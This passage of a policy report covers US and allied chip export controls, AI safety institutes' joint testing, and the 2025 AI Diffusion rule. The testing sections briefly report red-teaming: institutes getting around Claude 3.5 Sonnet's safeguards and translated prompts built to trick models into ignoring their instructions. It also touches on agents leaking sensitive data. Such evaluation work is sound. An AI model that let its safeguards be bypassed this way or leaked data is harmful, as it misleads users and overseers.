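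China still objected to both countries' controls. Its ambassador to the Netherlands criticised the Dutch plans in a Dutch newspaper in March. Schreinemacher replied in a letter to parliament on 21 April that the government was discussing the measures with China and would keep explaining them. When Japan announced its list, Beijing immediately warned against moves that "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" trade, according to Space Daily's *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment* (2023). On 3 July, three days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would need licences from August. Its commerce ministry said that it was not targeting any particular country, as the Dutch and Japanese had said of their own controls.

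The companies sounded calmer than the diplomats. ASML said in March that it would have to apply for licences to export its most advanced immersion machines, but the controls would take time to come into force, according to TechNode's *ASML responds to Dutch export controls on semiconductor technology to China* (2023). Japan's rules affected about ten companies, including Tokyo Electron, according to the Bangkok Post's *Japan tightens exports of chip gear*. Nishimura said METI had spoken to companies and understood the overall impact to be limited. DigiTimes expected Japanese suppliers to suffer more than American or Dutch ones because they had larger market shares in China. The harm would depend on how many licences METI granted.

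### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's problem was different because its companies bought chipmaking equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix made memory chips in China with American machines, and the October 2022 limits on memory covered their factories as well as Chinese ones. BIS could judge applications from such foreign-owned plants case by case, but a factory constantly needs new machines and parts, so one slow decision could hold up production.

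Shortly after 7 October, BIS gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their Chinese plants, according to CSIS. NBR says the main purpose was to spare the South Koreans from having to move production home in an impossibly short time. The exemptions left them dependent on Washington's goodwill. In February 2023, Estevez said the next arrangement would probably cap how advanced the chips from these plants could become, and that the cap would depend partly on what Chinese companies did.

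In October 2023 the United States made the permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended. South Korea had not adopted matching equipment controls, but Washington had less need to demand them while it could decide what American equipment the two companies received. CSIS argued, however, that South Korea's equipment makers would eventually have to be part of the agreement.

### The American update of October 2023

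On 17 October 2023 BIS revised its rules. It tightened the definition of a controlled AI chip, because Nvidia had designed versions for China that exchanged data just slowly enough to escape the original definition. It also required licences to sell these chips to more than 40 additional countries, to keep China from getting them indirectly. The Gulf states, which were planning large data centres, now needed US permission to buy the best American chips.

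BIS brought its equipment list closer to its allies' by adding many of the machines that Japan and the Netherlands had controlled. It also applied its zero threshold for American content to the older immersion machines that the Dutch had exempted, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. Japan was exempt because of its own controls, but the Netherlands did not yet qualify, so ASML needed an American licence to send its NXT:1970i and 1980i models to such factories. That requirement lasted until the Dutch government began licensing both models itself in September 2024, The Jordan Times reported.

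## 2024: American rules reach foreign-made machines, and the limits of allied law

The 2023 controls mainly covered new machines, but Chinese factories already had many older ones. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said publicly that the United States was asking allies to stop their companies from servicing some of them. No ally had fully copied the American restriction on servicing.

American officials also wanted Germany to stop Carl Zeiss, which makes optics for ASML's EUV machines, from shipping components for advanced chipmaking to China. CSIS, citing press reports from that month, describes the German government as reluctant. The Dutch government never announced a ban on servicing, but it allegedly declined to renew a licence that let ASML service machines in China and supply spare parts. If so, it handled servicing much as it had the EUV machine in 2019. Congress later took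 up the servicing demand in a clause of the MATCH Act.

### The Dutch take over licensing for two older machines

The Dutch government was more open about ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, the two older immersion DUV models that only Washington had been licensing. On 6 September 2024 the trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that exporters would need a Dutch licence for them from the next day. Klever gave security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). According to the announcement, officials would judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban".

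The Dutch requirement covers more buyers than the American one it replaced, since it applies to every destination outside the EU and to old factories as well as advanced ones. It may also be milder, because BIS's default was to refuse exports to Chinese-owned advanced factories. ASML called the measure a "technical change" and expected no effect on its 2024 financial outlook, NBC Miami reported. The main effect was therefore probably to move the decision on exports from Washington to The Hague.

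Some matching rules started outside Washington. On the day of Klever's announcement, BIS published controls that it described as consistent with those of international partners. The controls covered items including scanning electron microscopes, which Japan restricted in the same month.

### The rules of 2 December 2024

Three months later BIS made a much larger claim over foreign machines. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it reported that Chinese companies were still buying equipment from abroad that depended on American technology. Some manufacturers had used that technology to build the machines. Others had installed chips that no one could have made without it. BIS responded with two new foreign direct product rules:

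- **The countrywide rule** covers machines designed specifically for advanced chips. It applies to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- **The named-company rule** covers a longer list of equipment, including machines that ordinary factories use. It applies only if one of a small group of Chinese companies is buying the machine or has another part in the deal.

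Under either rule, a single chip can bring a machine under American jurisdiction, because BIS presumes that the chip's factory used at least one American tool. The machine's manufacturer has to resolve whether it did before shipping the machine.

BIS also changed the de minimis rule. For machines covered by the two new rules, the threshold falls to zero if the machine contains an American chip. The foreign direct product rules apply to machines with chips made abroad, so without this change a manufacturer might have avoided them by using a few chips made in the United States.

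On the same day, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List. Nine of these, along with seven entries already on the list, came under the new restrictions on foreign-made goods, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The other 131 additions included companies that make chipmaking equipment, because BIS wanted to slow both China's chip production and its efforts to replace foreign machines.

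The new rules were looser in one respect. BIS moved seven kinds of machine, including the less advanced immersion DUV models, from the countrywide list to a list that mainly affects the named companies, because it reasoned that factories making older chips had legitimate uses for them. An unlisted Chinese factory that made only older chips could now buy these machines more easily from American suppliers, while a named company found it harder to buy them from anyone.

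The rules again covered servicing. A factory often has to renew a software key periodically to keep using a machine or program it has already paid for. BIS specified that a key needs a licence whenever the software or hardware it unlocks would need one, even if the customer obtained the original before the control existed. It also warned suppliers to investigate before servicing a machine that someone had altered for more advanced production.

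### The same machine from Japan and from South Korea

Suppose a Chinese packaging plant wants a machine that etches deep vertical holes through silicon. Manufacturers use such holes to connect stacked memory chips. BIS added this type of machine to its countrywide list in December. The machine contains no American parts, but it has one control chip from Taiwan. The plant makes no advanced chips and is not on the Entity List.

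If a Japanese company ships the machine from Japan, it goes through these steps:

1. The machine matches a description on the American list.
2. It is going to China.
3. It contains a chip, which BIS presumes a factory made with American tools. The machine is therefore under American jurisdiction.
4. Japan is on a list of 33 countries whose exporters BIS exempts from the licence requirement, as long as they are not Chinese-owned. The company needs no American licence under the new rule, only whatever licence Japan requires.

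A South Korean company shipping the same machine from South Korea gets the same answers to the first three steps. But South Korea is not among the 33 countries, so the company has to try a second exemption, for countries with equivalent controls. BIS counts controls as equivalent only if the exporting country has the machine on its own control list and applies the same policy when it reviews applications. South Korea did not meet this test, according to CSIS, so the company has to apply to BIS for a license. BIS would consider the application case by case because the buyer's plant makes no advanced chips. It would presume a refusal if the buyer were a Chinese-owned factory that made them.

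The exemption depends on where the exporter is located. If the Japanese company sold the machine through a subsidiary in Malaysia, the subsidiary would need an American licence too.

### Why the exemption was both a reward and a threat

The 33 exempt countries include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, Canada and Australia, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel or India. BIS explained that the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the important machines. But South Korea belongs to the same regimes, and not all 33 governments had used their authority. A more likely explanation is that Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted controls, South Korea makes the equipment but had not adopted them, and Washington lost nothing by exempting countries like Iceland that supply hardly any.

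The exemption rewarded these countries by letting their own officials keep deciding which machines their companies could sell. They could even approve a sale to China that an American company could not make. This left room for the backfilling Washington was trying to prevent, so the exemption made sense only if BIS expected these governments to keep tightening their controls.

The threat was that BIS could withdraw the exemption. It had claimed jurisdiction over the Japanese machine and then waived the licence requirement, so removing Japan from the exemption list would bring that requirement into force. American law lets BIS do this without first consulting the public. Japan might then have trouble qualifying for the second exemption, because it reviews exports to China case by case, while the United States reviews many of them under a presumption of denial. The same goes for the Netherlands.

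The named-company rule gave South Korea an intermediate position. Its exporters needed American licences only for machines on BIS's new, less restricted list, and would need none if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. Taiwanese companies shipping from Taiwan needed licences for a much wider range of equipment.

Japan and the Netherlands both moved to add controls soon afterwards. On 15 January 2025 Klever announced that exporters would need licences for some measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes the added controls as covering a very limited number of goods and technologies. BIS had added measuring and inspection machines to its own controls in December. Two days after the Dutch announcement, Japan proposed to control 21 more items, including chipmaking equipment.

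The timing suggests that the three governments had discussed these steps, but it doesn't prove that the exemption caused them. Japan was already under pressure. About half of its chipmaking equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, and in October two senior members of the US House committee on China wrote to its ambassador to demand urgent action. Germany had added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list in July 2024, five months before the exemption. German officials told CSIS they did so to align with the American controls.

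China retaliated mainly against the United States. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers and restricted graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). When Japan proposed its new list in January, China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls and reserved the right to respond.

### No exemption for South Korean memory

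The December rules also covered high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies were importing for AI processors of their own design. BIS set the limit by how much data a stack of memory chips can move for its size:

$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth in gigabytes per second}}{\text{area in square millimetres}}$$

A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second and takes up 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. Every stack then in production was above the limit. BIS limited density because designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

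By default, BIS refuses licences for memory going to Chinese-owned companies and approves them for foreign-owned companies in China. Stacks below 3.3 can go to China without an individual licence under strict conditions. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant. If the plant does not belong to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the memory seller, which counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% must be explained before business continues. The finished chips must also stay below the American limits for AI chips.

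An existing foreign direct product rule extended the American memory control to SK Hynix's and Samsung's factories in South Korea. CSIS suggests that South Korea might win a future exemption for both equipment and memory by adopting equivalent controls. However, the text of the rule offers this exemption only for equipment, so South Korean companies would still need American licences for memory even if Seoul adopted an identical memory control.

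South Korea therefore had less to gain from joining, and it had much to lose. In 2022 roughly 60% of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, including foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. The South Korean government also feared Chinese retaliation.

### What allied law allows

American officials sometimes ask allies for controls that allied law does not provide for. The table draws on CSIS's March 2025 comparison of the laws and adds the main changes since then.

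| | Listed goods | Named buyers | Uses of unlisted goods | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Common list, which member states apply | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction; military use in countries under an arms embargo; cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Netherlands | EU list and national additions | Only through EU sanctions | Same as EU | Same as EU |
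| Germany | EU list and national additions | Only through sanctions | Same as EU | Same as EU |
| Japan | International lists and national additions | Organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | International lists and, since August 2024, potentially those of smaller groups of countries | Organisations under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
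| Taiwan | List based on the EU's, with 12 categories of chipmaking equipment restricted for China | Its own entity list, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | None in export-control law |

Allied governments have the most freedom in choosing which goods to control. The Netherlands and Japan can both control items outside the Wassenaar lists. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree refers to this power, and the Dutch government cited Article 9 when it controlled chipmaking equipment in 2023. Article 48 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for goods whose export the government considers a threat to international peace and security. Neither Article 9 nor Article 48 requires an international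 body to list the goods first.

The Dutch government must show a public security or human rights reason to use Article 9, so it could not use it merely to protect ASML's technological lead, even though preserving Dutch leadership is one of its policy aims. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also agreed in its founding document not to direct it against any country. This makes governments reluctant to name China, but they can still refuse a particular sale to a Chinese factory.

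South Korea had less freedom until August 2024 because its Foreign Trade Act tied its control list to the international regimes. An amendment that month added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which potentially allowed the government to adopt controls agreed on by a smaller group of countries, such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The law was therefore probably no longer the main obstacle when BIS left South Korea off its exemption list in December 2024, but the government had still not adopted such controls by March 2025.

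The EU has also extended its common list without waiting for Russia's agreement at Wassenaar. The effect still depends on national governments, which decide on licence applications and could in principle approve them all. Article 10 of the regulation lets one member state use another's national list to stop a worrying export. For example, German officials could require a licence for a machine that only the Netherlands had listed.

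Controls on named companies are harder for Europeans because the EU and its members have no counterpart to the American Entity List, and sanctions require every member state to agree. Japan's list of foreign organisations concentrates on weapons programmes. CSIS found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had.

Taiwan changed that three months later, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list. Taiwanese companies now needed their own government's permission to export controlled goods to either. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American controls, but in October 2024 TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had been making chips for another Chinese company, Xiamen Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Listing Huawei lets Taiwan punish direct sales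 to the company under its own law, but it would not have caught the Sophgo orders unless TSMC or the government had known where the chips were going.

American and allied controls on end uses and services differ partly because governments interpret their powers differently. Both began with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS decided that helping to make advanced chips in China could contribute to such weapons, and so required licences for that help. Allied governments have similar powers over services but don't regard ordinary chip production as a weapons programme. They could in theory adopt the American interpretation, though their courts might not accept it.

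Even without it, the Dutch and Japanese governments can do much of what Washington asked for in March 2024 by refusing licences for the controlled parts, software and technical information that a repair needs. But they can't easily stop an engineer from giving advice that uses none of these. South Korea and Taiwan partly close this gap with laws against leaking industrial technology, and Taiwan reviews trips to China by employees in sensitive fields. DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, found that the Chinese chip designer Bitmain had avoided the need for travel by employing Taiwanese engineers who worked from home.

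## 2023 and 2024: governments build testing institutes and compare risk frameworks

While BIS was extending its licence rules to foreign machines, other American officials were asking many of the same allies to test AI models in compatible ways. These officials had no licences to withhold as leverage, and all the commitments governments made to each other about testing in 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. The United States was one of several governments proposing ideas.

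### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. TIME reported that the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute there. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including China, resolved to identify shared risks and build policies to deal with them. They accepted that these policies might differ by country.

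Ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies in a smaller session on testing, without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments "will plan to" work towards common methods, and would share results where it was safe. They also saw a growing role for each government in arranging outside tests of models developed in its own country. Most leading developers were American, so this gave Washington the largest role. Four developers agreed at the summit to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

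On 1 April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI testing. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists only what the two countries' institutes "intend to" do, such as developing a shared approach to evaluations and exploring staff exchanges. One item, a joint test of at least one publicly accessible model, was specific enough for outsiders to check, and the institutes carried it out that autumn.

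The next summit, in Seoul in May, produced promises from governments and companies. The ten countries and the EU from the Bletchley testing session signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which committed them to a "shared ambition" to build a network of institutes. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU planned to define when a model's risks become severe, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) records their hope of having proposals ready before the French summit in February 2025. China attended but did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

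The companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu.ai and South Korea's Samsung, agreed to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the policy database AGORA, reproduces the text. But each company chose its own limits, and no government could penalise a company for ignoring them.

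The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* explains that the founding members included Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, but not Germany or Italy, which had. American officials hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to a fact sheet NIST published for the meeting. The members agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have, including that others could reproduce them, which the members' first joint exercise had just shown to be difficult.

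### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran public tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to know what happens when separate teams run the same test. They weren't trying to learn much about the model, which was probably already near the top score on the two tests in the table. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results.

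| Institute | School maths, answers correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it write out its reasoning, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. The teams had set different limits on the length of the model's response, and a response cut off before the final number gets no credit, even if the reasoning is good. They also used different software to extract the answer from the text.

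The gap on the reading test had another cause. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "ASML" and the model writes "Dutch company ASML". Recall is 1 but precision is one third, so the score is 0.5. An instruction to be brief can therefore raise the score without making the model better at reading. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions, and its score was almost ten points higher than the British team's.

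Debugging can't settle which of those scores is right, because the answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. Institutes have to agree on that before they can agree on a method. Basic instructions are fairer for measuring what an ordinary user will get, but a tester checking whether a determined criminal could get something dangerous out of a model should try as hard as the criminal would.

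### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American institutes also tested models before their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute early access. The first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Each institute ran its own tests and the two compared findings, according to their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

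For the hacking tests, the evaluators ran the model as an agent. Their software gave it a task, ran its commands on an isolated computer, sent back the results, and repeated this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The Americans used 40 public challenges, of which Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, and Sonnet led by 36% to 29% on those at "apprentice" level. The two institutes ranked the models differently, but the margins were too small to mean much.

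The US and UK AI safety institutes could both usually get around Sonnet's safeguards. Only the US institute published results on biology. It found that Sonnet could beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had specialised software tools (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The institutes published their test of OpenAI's o1 in December. On the same 40 American challenges, o1 scored 45% and the best comparison model 35%. These figures count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. When the Americans averaged over single tries instead, o1 scored 35%, according to the o1 technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The choice matters most for tasks that a model can do occasionally. If it succeeds one time in five, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

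$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A hacker who can immediately tell whether an attack worked can try again if it fails, so the ten-try score is often more relevant.

The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools. The evaluators adjusted their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors, but thought that a better-adapted version might score higher. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges, but the technical report gives 46%, level with the best comparison model.

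Another problem is that the best scores among the comparison models changed between the two rounds, although the four models listed for the o1 test were the same four that the institutes had run in the Sonnet test. The best of them solved 36% of the British apprentice-level challenges in the Sonnet test and 46% in the o1 test. On an American test of machine-learning engineering, the best score fell from 57% to 49%. If both rounds ran all four models on each test, the evaluators had most likely changed their set-up. Neither institute wanted anyone to treat the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

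The scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put average success on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Ten languages, then agents

In the first exercise, the American institute tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it performed best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, though the institute had written its worked examples only in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise to test safeguards in other languages more carefully, and first published results in February 2025, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

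*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran them all on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged each response, and human speakers of the language then checked its judgments.

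Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, typically by no more than 10 to 15%. The institutes' lessons about testing were probably more useful. Literal translation left English names in foreign sentences, which made for a poor test. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models tended not to refuse bluntly, while in several other languages they gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. Evaluators have to decide whether each of these responses counts as a refusal, and the model used to judge responses was not reliable enough to decide alone. Most results came from a single run with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

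The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led that on cybersecurity. As in the first exercise, the institutes cared more about method than scores, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

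The United States did not take part in this third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes no other American absence, but Vij and colleagues' list of participants leaves the United States out of the second exercise as well. The agent exercise had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, so the Singaporean and South Korean institutes ran their own test of 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee. They published it as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

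### The NIST framework and its crosswalks

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications and follows the four parts of NIST's January 2023 framework. Under "govern", it names a manager with the power to stop the project. Under "map", it works out who will apply and notices that the training data comes from past loan decisions, in which its staff may have treated women unfairly. Under "measure", it compares how the model treats men and women. Under "manage", it retrains the model, adds human review or drops the project.

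NIST and its partners have published crosswalks, tables showing which parts of two countries' frameworks correspond. Singapore's came out in October 2023 and covers AI Verify, the government's testing framework and software. Fairness is a good example of how the matching works:

| | NIST framework | Singapore's AI Verify |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (item 2.11 under "measure") | Explains how it chose its fairness measure, and runs software that calculates it for each group |
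| What the bank might record | Approval of 80% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women | The same two figures, with the reasons for using that measure |
| Largest gap allowed | None set | None set |

The bank can do the work once and use it for both frameworks. It still has to decide for itself whether a gap of ten points is acceptable.

Japan's 2024 crosswalks compare the NIST framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Both include safety, fairness and privacy, but Japan's ten principles also include fair competition and public education, which are not among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A crosswalk lets both governments keep their own lists, so it aligns them much less closely than copying an export control list would.

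### A voluntary code and a European law

In October 2023, the G7 countries, chaired by Japan, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. This Hiroshima code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, reporting their limitations publicly and labelling AI-generated content. It is more specific than the NIST framework about what developers of powerful models should do, but it is equally voluntary. The leaders in Seoul backed the code by name in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

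Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed binding requirements on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. They must document their models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American developers must comply if they want European customers, so the EU regulates foreign companies through access to its market, much as BIS regulates them through their use of American components.

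The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, this gives:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

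The model from the first joint exercise is therefore well over the European threshold. It was under the American one because an October 2023 executive order required developers to report safety-test results only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

### Who copied whom

The UK government claimed in May 2024 that the new public institutes were similar to its own, which it called the world's first. The timing is consistent with British influence. The United States, Japan and Singapore all set up institutes within months of the Bletchley summit, and the EU created an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted. But Washington announced its institute at that summit and put it inside NIST, which had been working on AI risk for years. The software is better evidence of British influence. When the American institute tested o1 on its 40 hacking challenges, it rebuilt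 the agents on Inspect, a testing tool from the British institute.

American influence is easier to see in the lists of good practice, where governments were partly copying companies, most of them American. In July 2023 leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. That autumn the UK government published nine safety processes for AI developers and acknowledged that six of them matched those commitments. Another of the nine, deciding in advance which dangers will trigger which safeguards, closely resembled a policy that Anthropic had published in September. The same idea became the core of the companies' promises in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks of twelve developers, finds that legislation now draws on such frameworks.

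The crosswalks are weaker evidence of copying than they look. Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022, eight months before NIST finished its framework, and the two governments mapped the frameworks to each other afterwards.

Few partners copied the EU's legal duties in this period. The main exception was South Korea, whose parliament passed an AI law in December 2024 with special duties for high-impact uses and for models trained with large amounts of computing power. The law is structured like the EU's, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. After Bletchley, an academic quoted by King's College London predicted that Britain would end up using other countries' frameworks because it had none of its own. This has come true for British companies that sell models in the EU.

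The partners mostly borrowed from one another in testing. The second joint exercise combined Singapore's software with a Japanese prompt set and others from American organisations, and each institute checked the responses in languages its staff knew. Australia joined the network as a founding member without a dedicated institute. It was still setting one up in May 2026, when it signed a testing agreement with Britain, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

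## January to May 2025: the rule that sorted allies into tiers

The testing institutes relied on goodwill, but in January 2025 BIS tried to tie American standards to access to advanced AI chips, which partners badly wanted. It issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule would have required a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions and limits that depended on the buyer's country. It also created the first American export control on AI models. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

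BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits if trustworthy operators ran the models securely. So it wanted AI chips to spread, but only to places where it could track them.

### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The middle group contained almost every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states. The third group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia.

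Six weeks before the Framework, BIS had exempted Poland and Switzerland from its new licence requirement for chipmaking machines, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Framework instead exempted South Korea and Taiwan from its limits on chip purchases, but not Poland or Switzerland. A likely reason is that the machine rules covered what a country's own companies might sell to China, while the Framework covered where finished AI chips would end up. Limiting purchases by South Korea and Taiwan would also have been awkward, since both help make those chips.

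### What a company could install

BIS measured computing power in units of total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates for each chip:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a German, a Polish and a Chinese company each ordered 60,000 H100s for a data centre in its own country, each order would come to about 949 million TPP.

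The German company could buy the chips without a licence if it signed a statement promising, among other things, not to pass them to companies outside the first group without BIS's permission.

The Polish company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but filling its order that way would take 35 years. It could also apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would normally approve applications until Poland reached its national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and refuse them after that. The company's order would exceed that limit even if nobody else in Poland bought any chips. BIS could double the limit if the Polish government made security commitments to Washington.

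The company's other option was to become an approved operator, called a "national validated end user". Its chips would then count against a separate limit, which rose each quarter. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets this limit at 949.5 million TPP for the second quarter of 2025, so the 60,000 chips would fall just under it.

The Chinese company could expect BIS to refuse a licence, and it could not use either of the other two routes. Moving the project to Germany would not help, because BIS applied the same policy to any company with a Chinese parent. The table gives the limits in H100s, with figures for the Polish company from Tom's Hardware.

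| | German company in Germany | Polish company in Poland | Chinese company in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a licence | No limit | 1,700 a year | None |
| With an ordinary licence | Unnecessary | A share of Poland's 50,000, or of 100,000 with government commitments | BIS presumes refusal |
| As an approved operator | Unnecessary | Up to 320,000 by 2027 | Not eligible |

Cloud companies from the first group could apply for a broader approval covering data centres in many countries. Approved companies could put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the first group, and up to 25% in all such countries together. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Poland. A Polish company might have found it easier to rent 60,000 chips from an American cloud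 provider than to own them. That was a problem for governments that wanted national companies to run their data centres.

### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. The Framework required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those whose weights have not been published. The control started at 10²⁶ training calculations, the same threshold as in the October 2023 executive order. But BIS would exempt a closed model trained with less computing power than was needed to match the best published one, because there was little point in controlling a model when anyone could download an equivalent.

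Companies from the first group could receive controlled weights without a licence anywhere except the embargoed countries, if they stored them securely. For companies from anywhere else, BIS would refuse a licence by default, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains.

BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights. If a French company had trained a large enough closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips, the weights would have come under American jurisdiction even if no American had worked on the model. The company would have needed BIS's permission to give a customer in Warsaw a copy of the weights, but not to let that customer use the model over the internet.

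### Security standards as the price of chips

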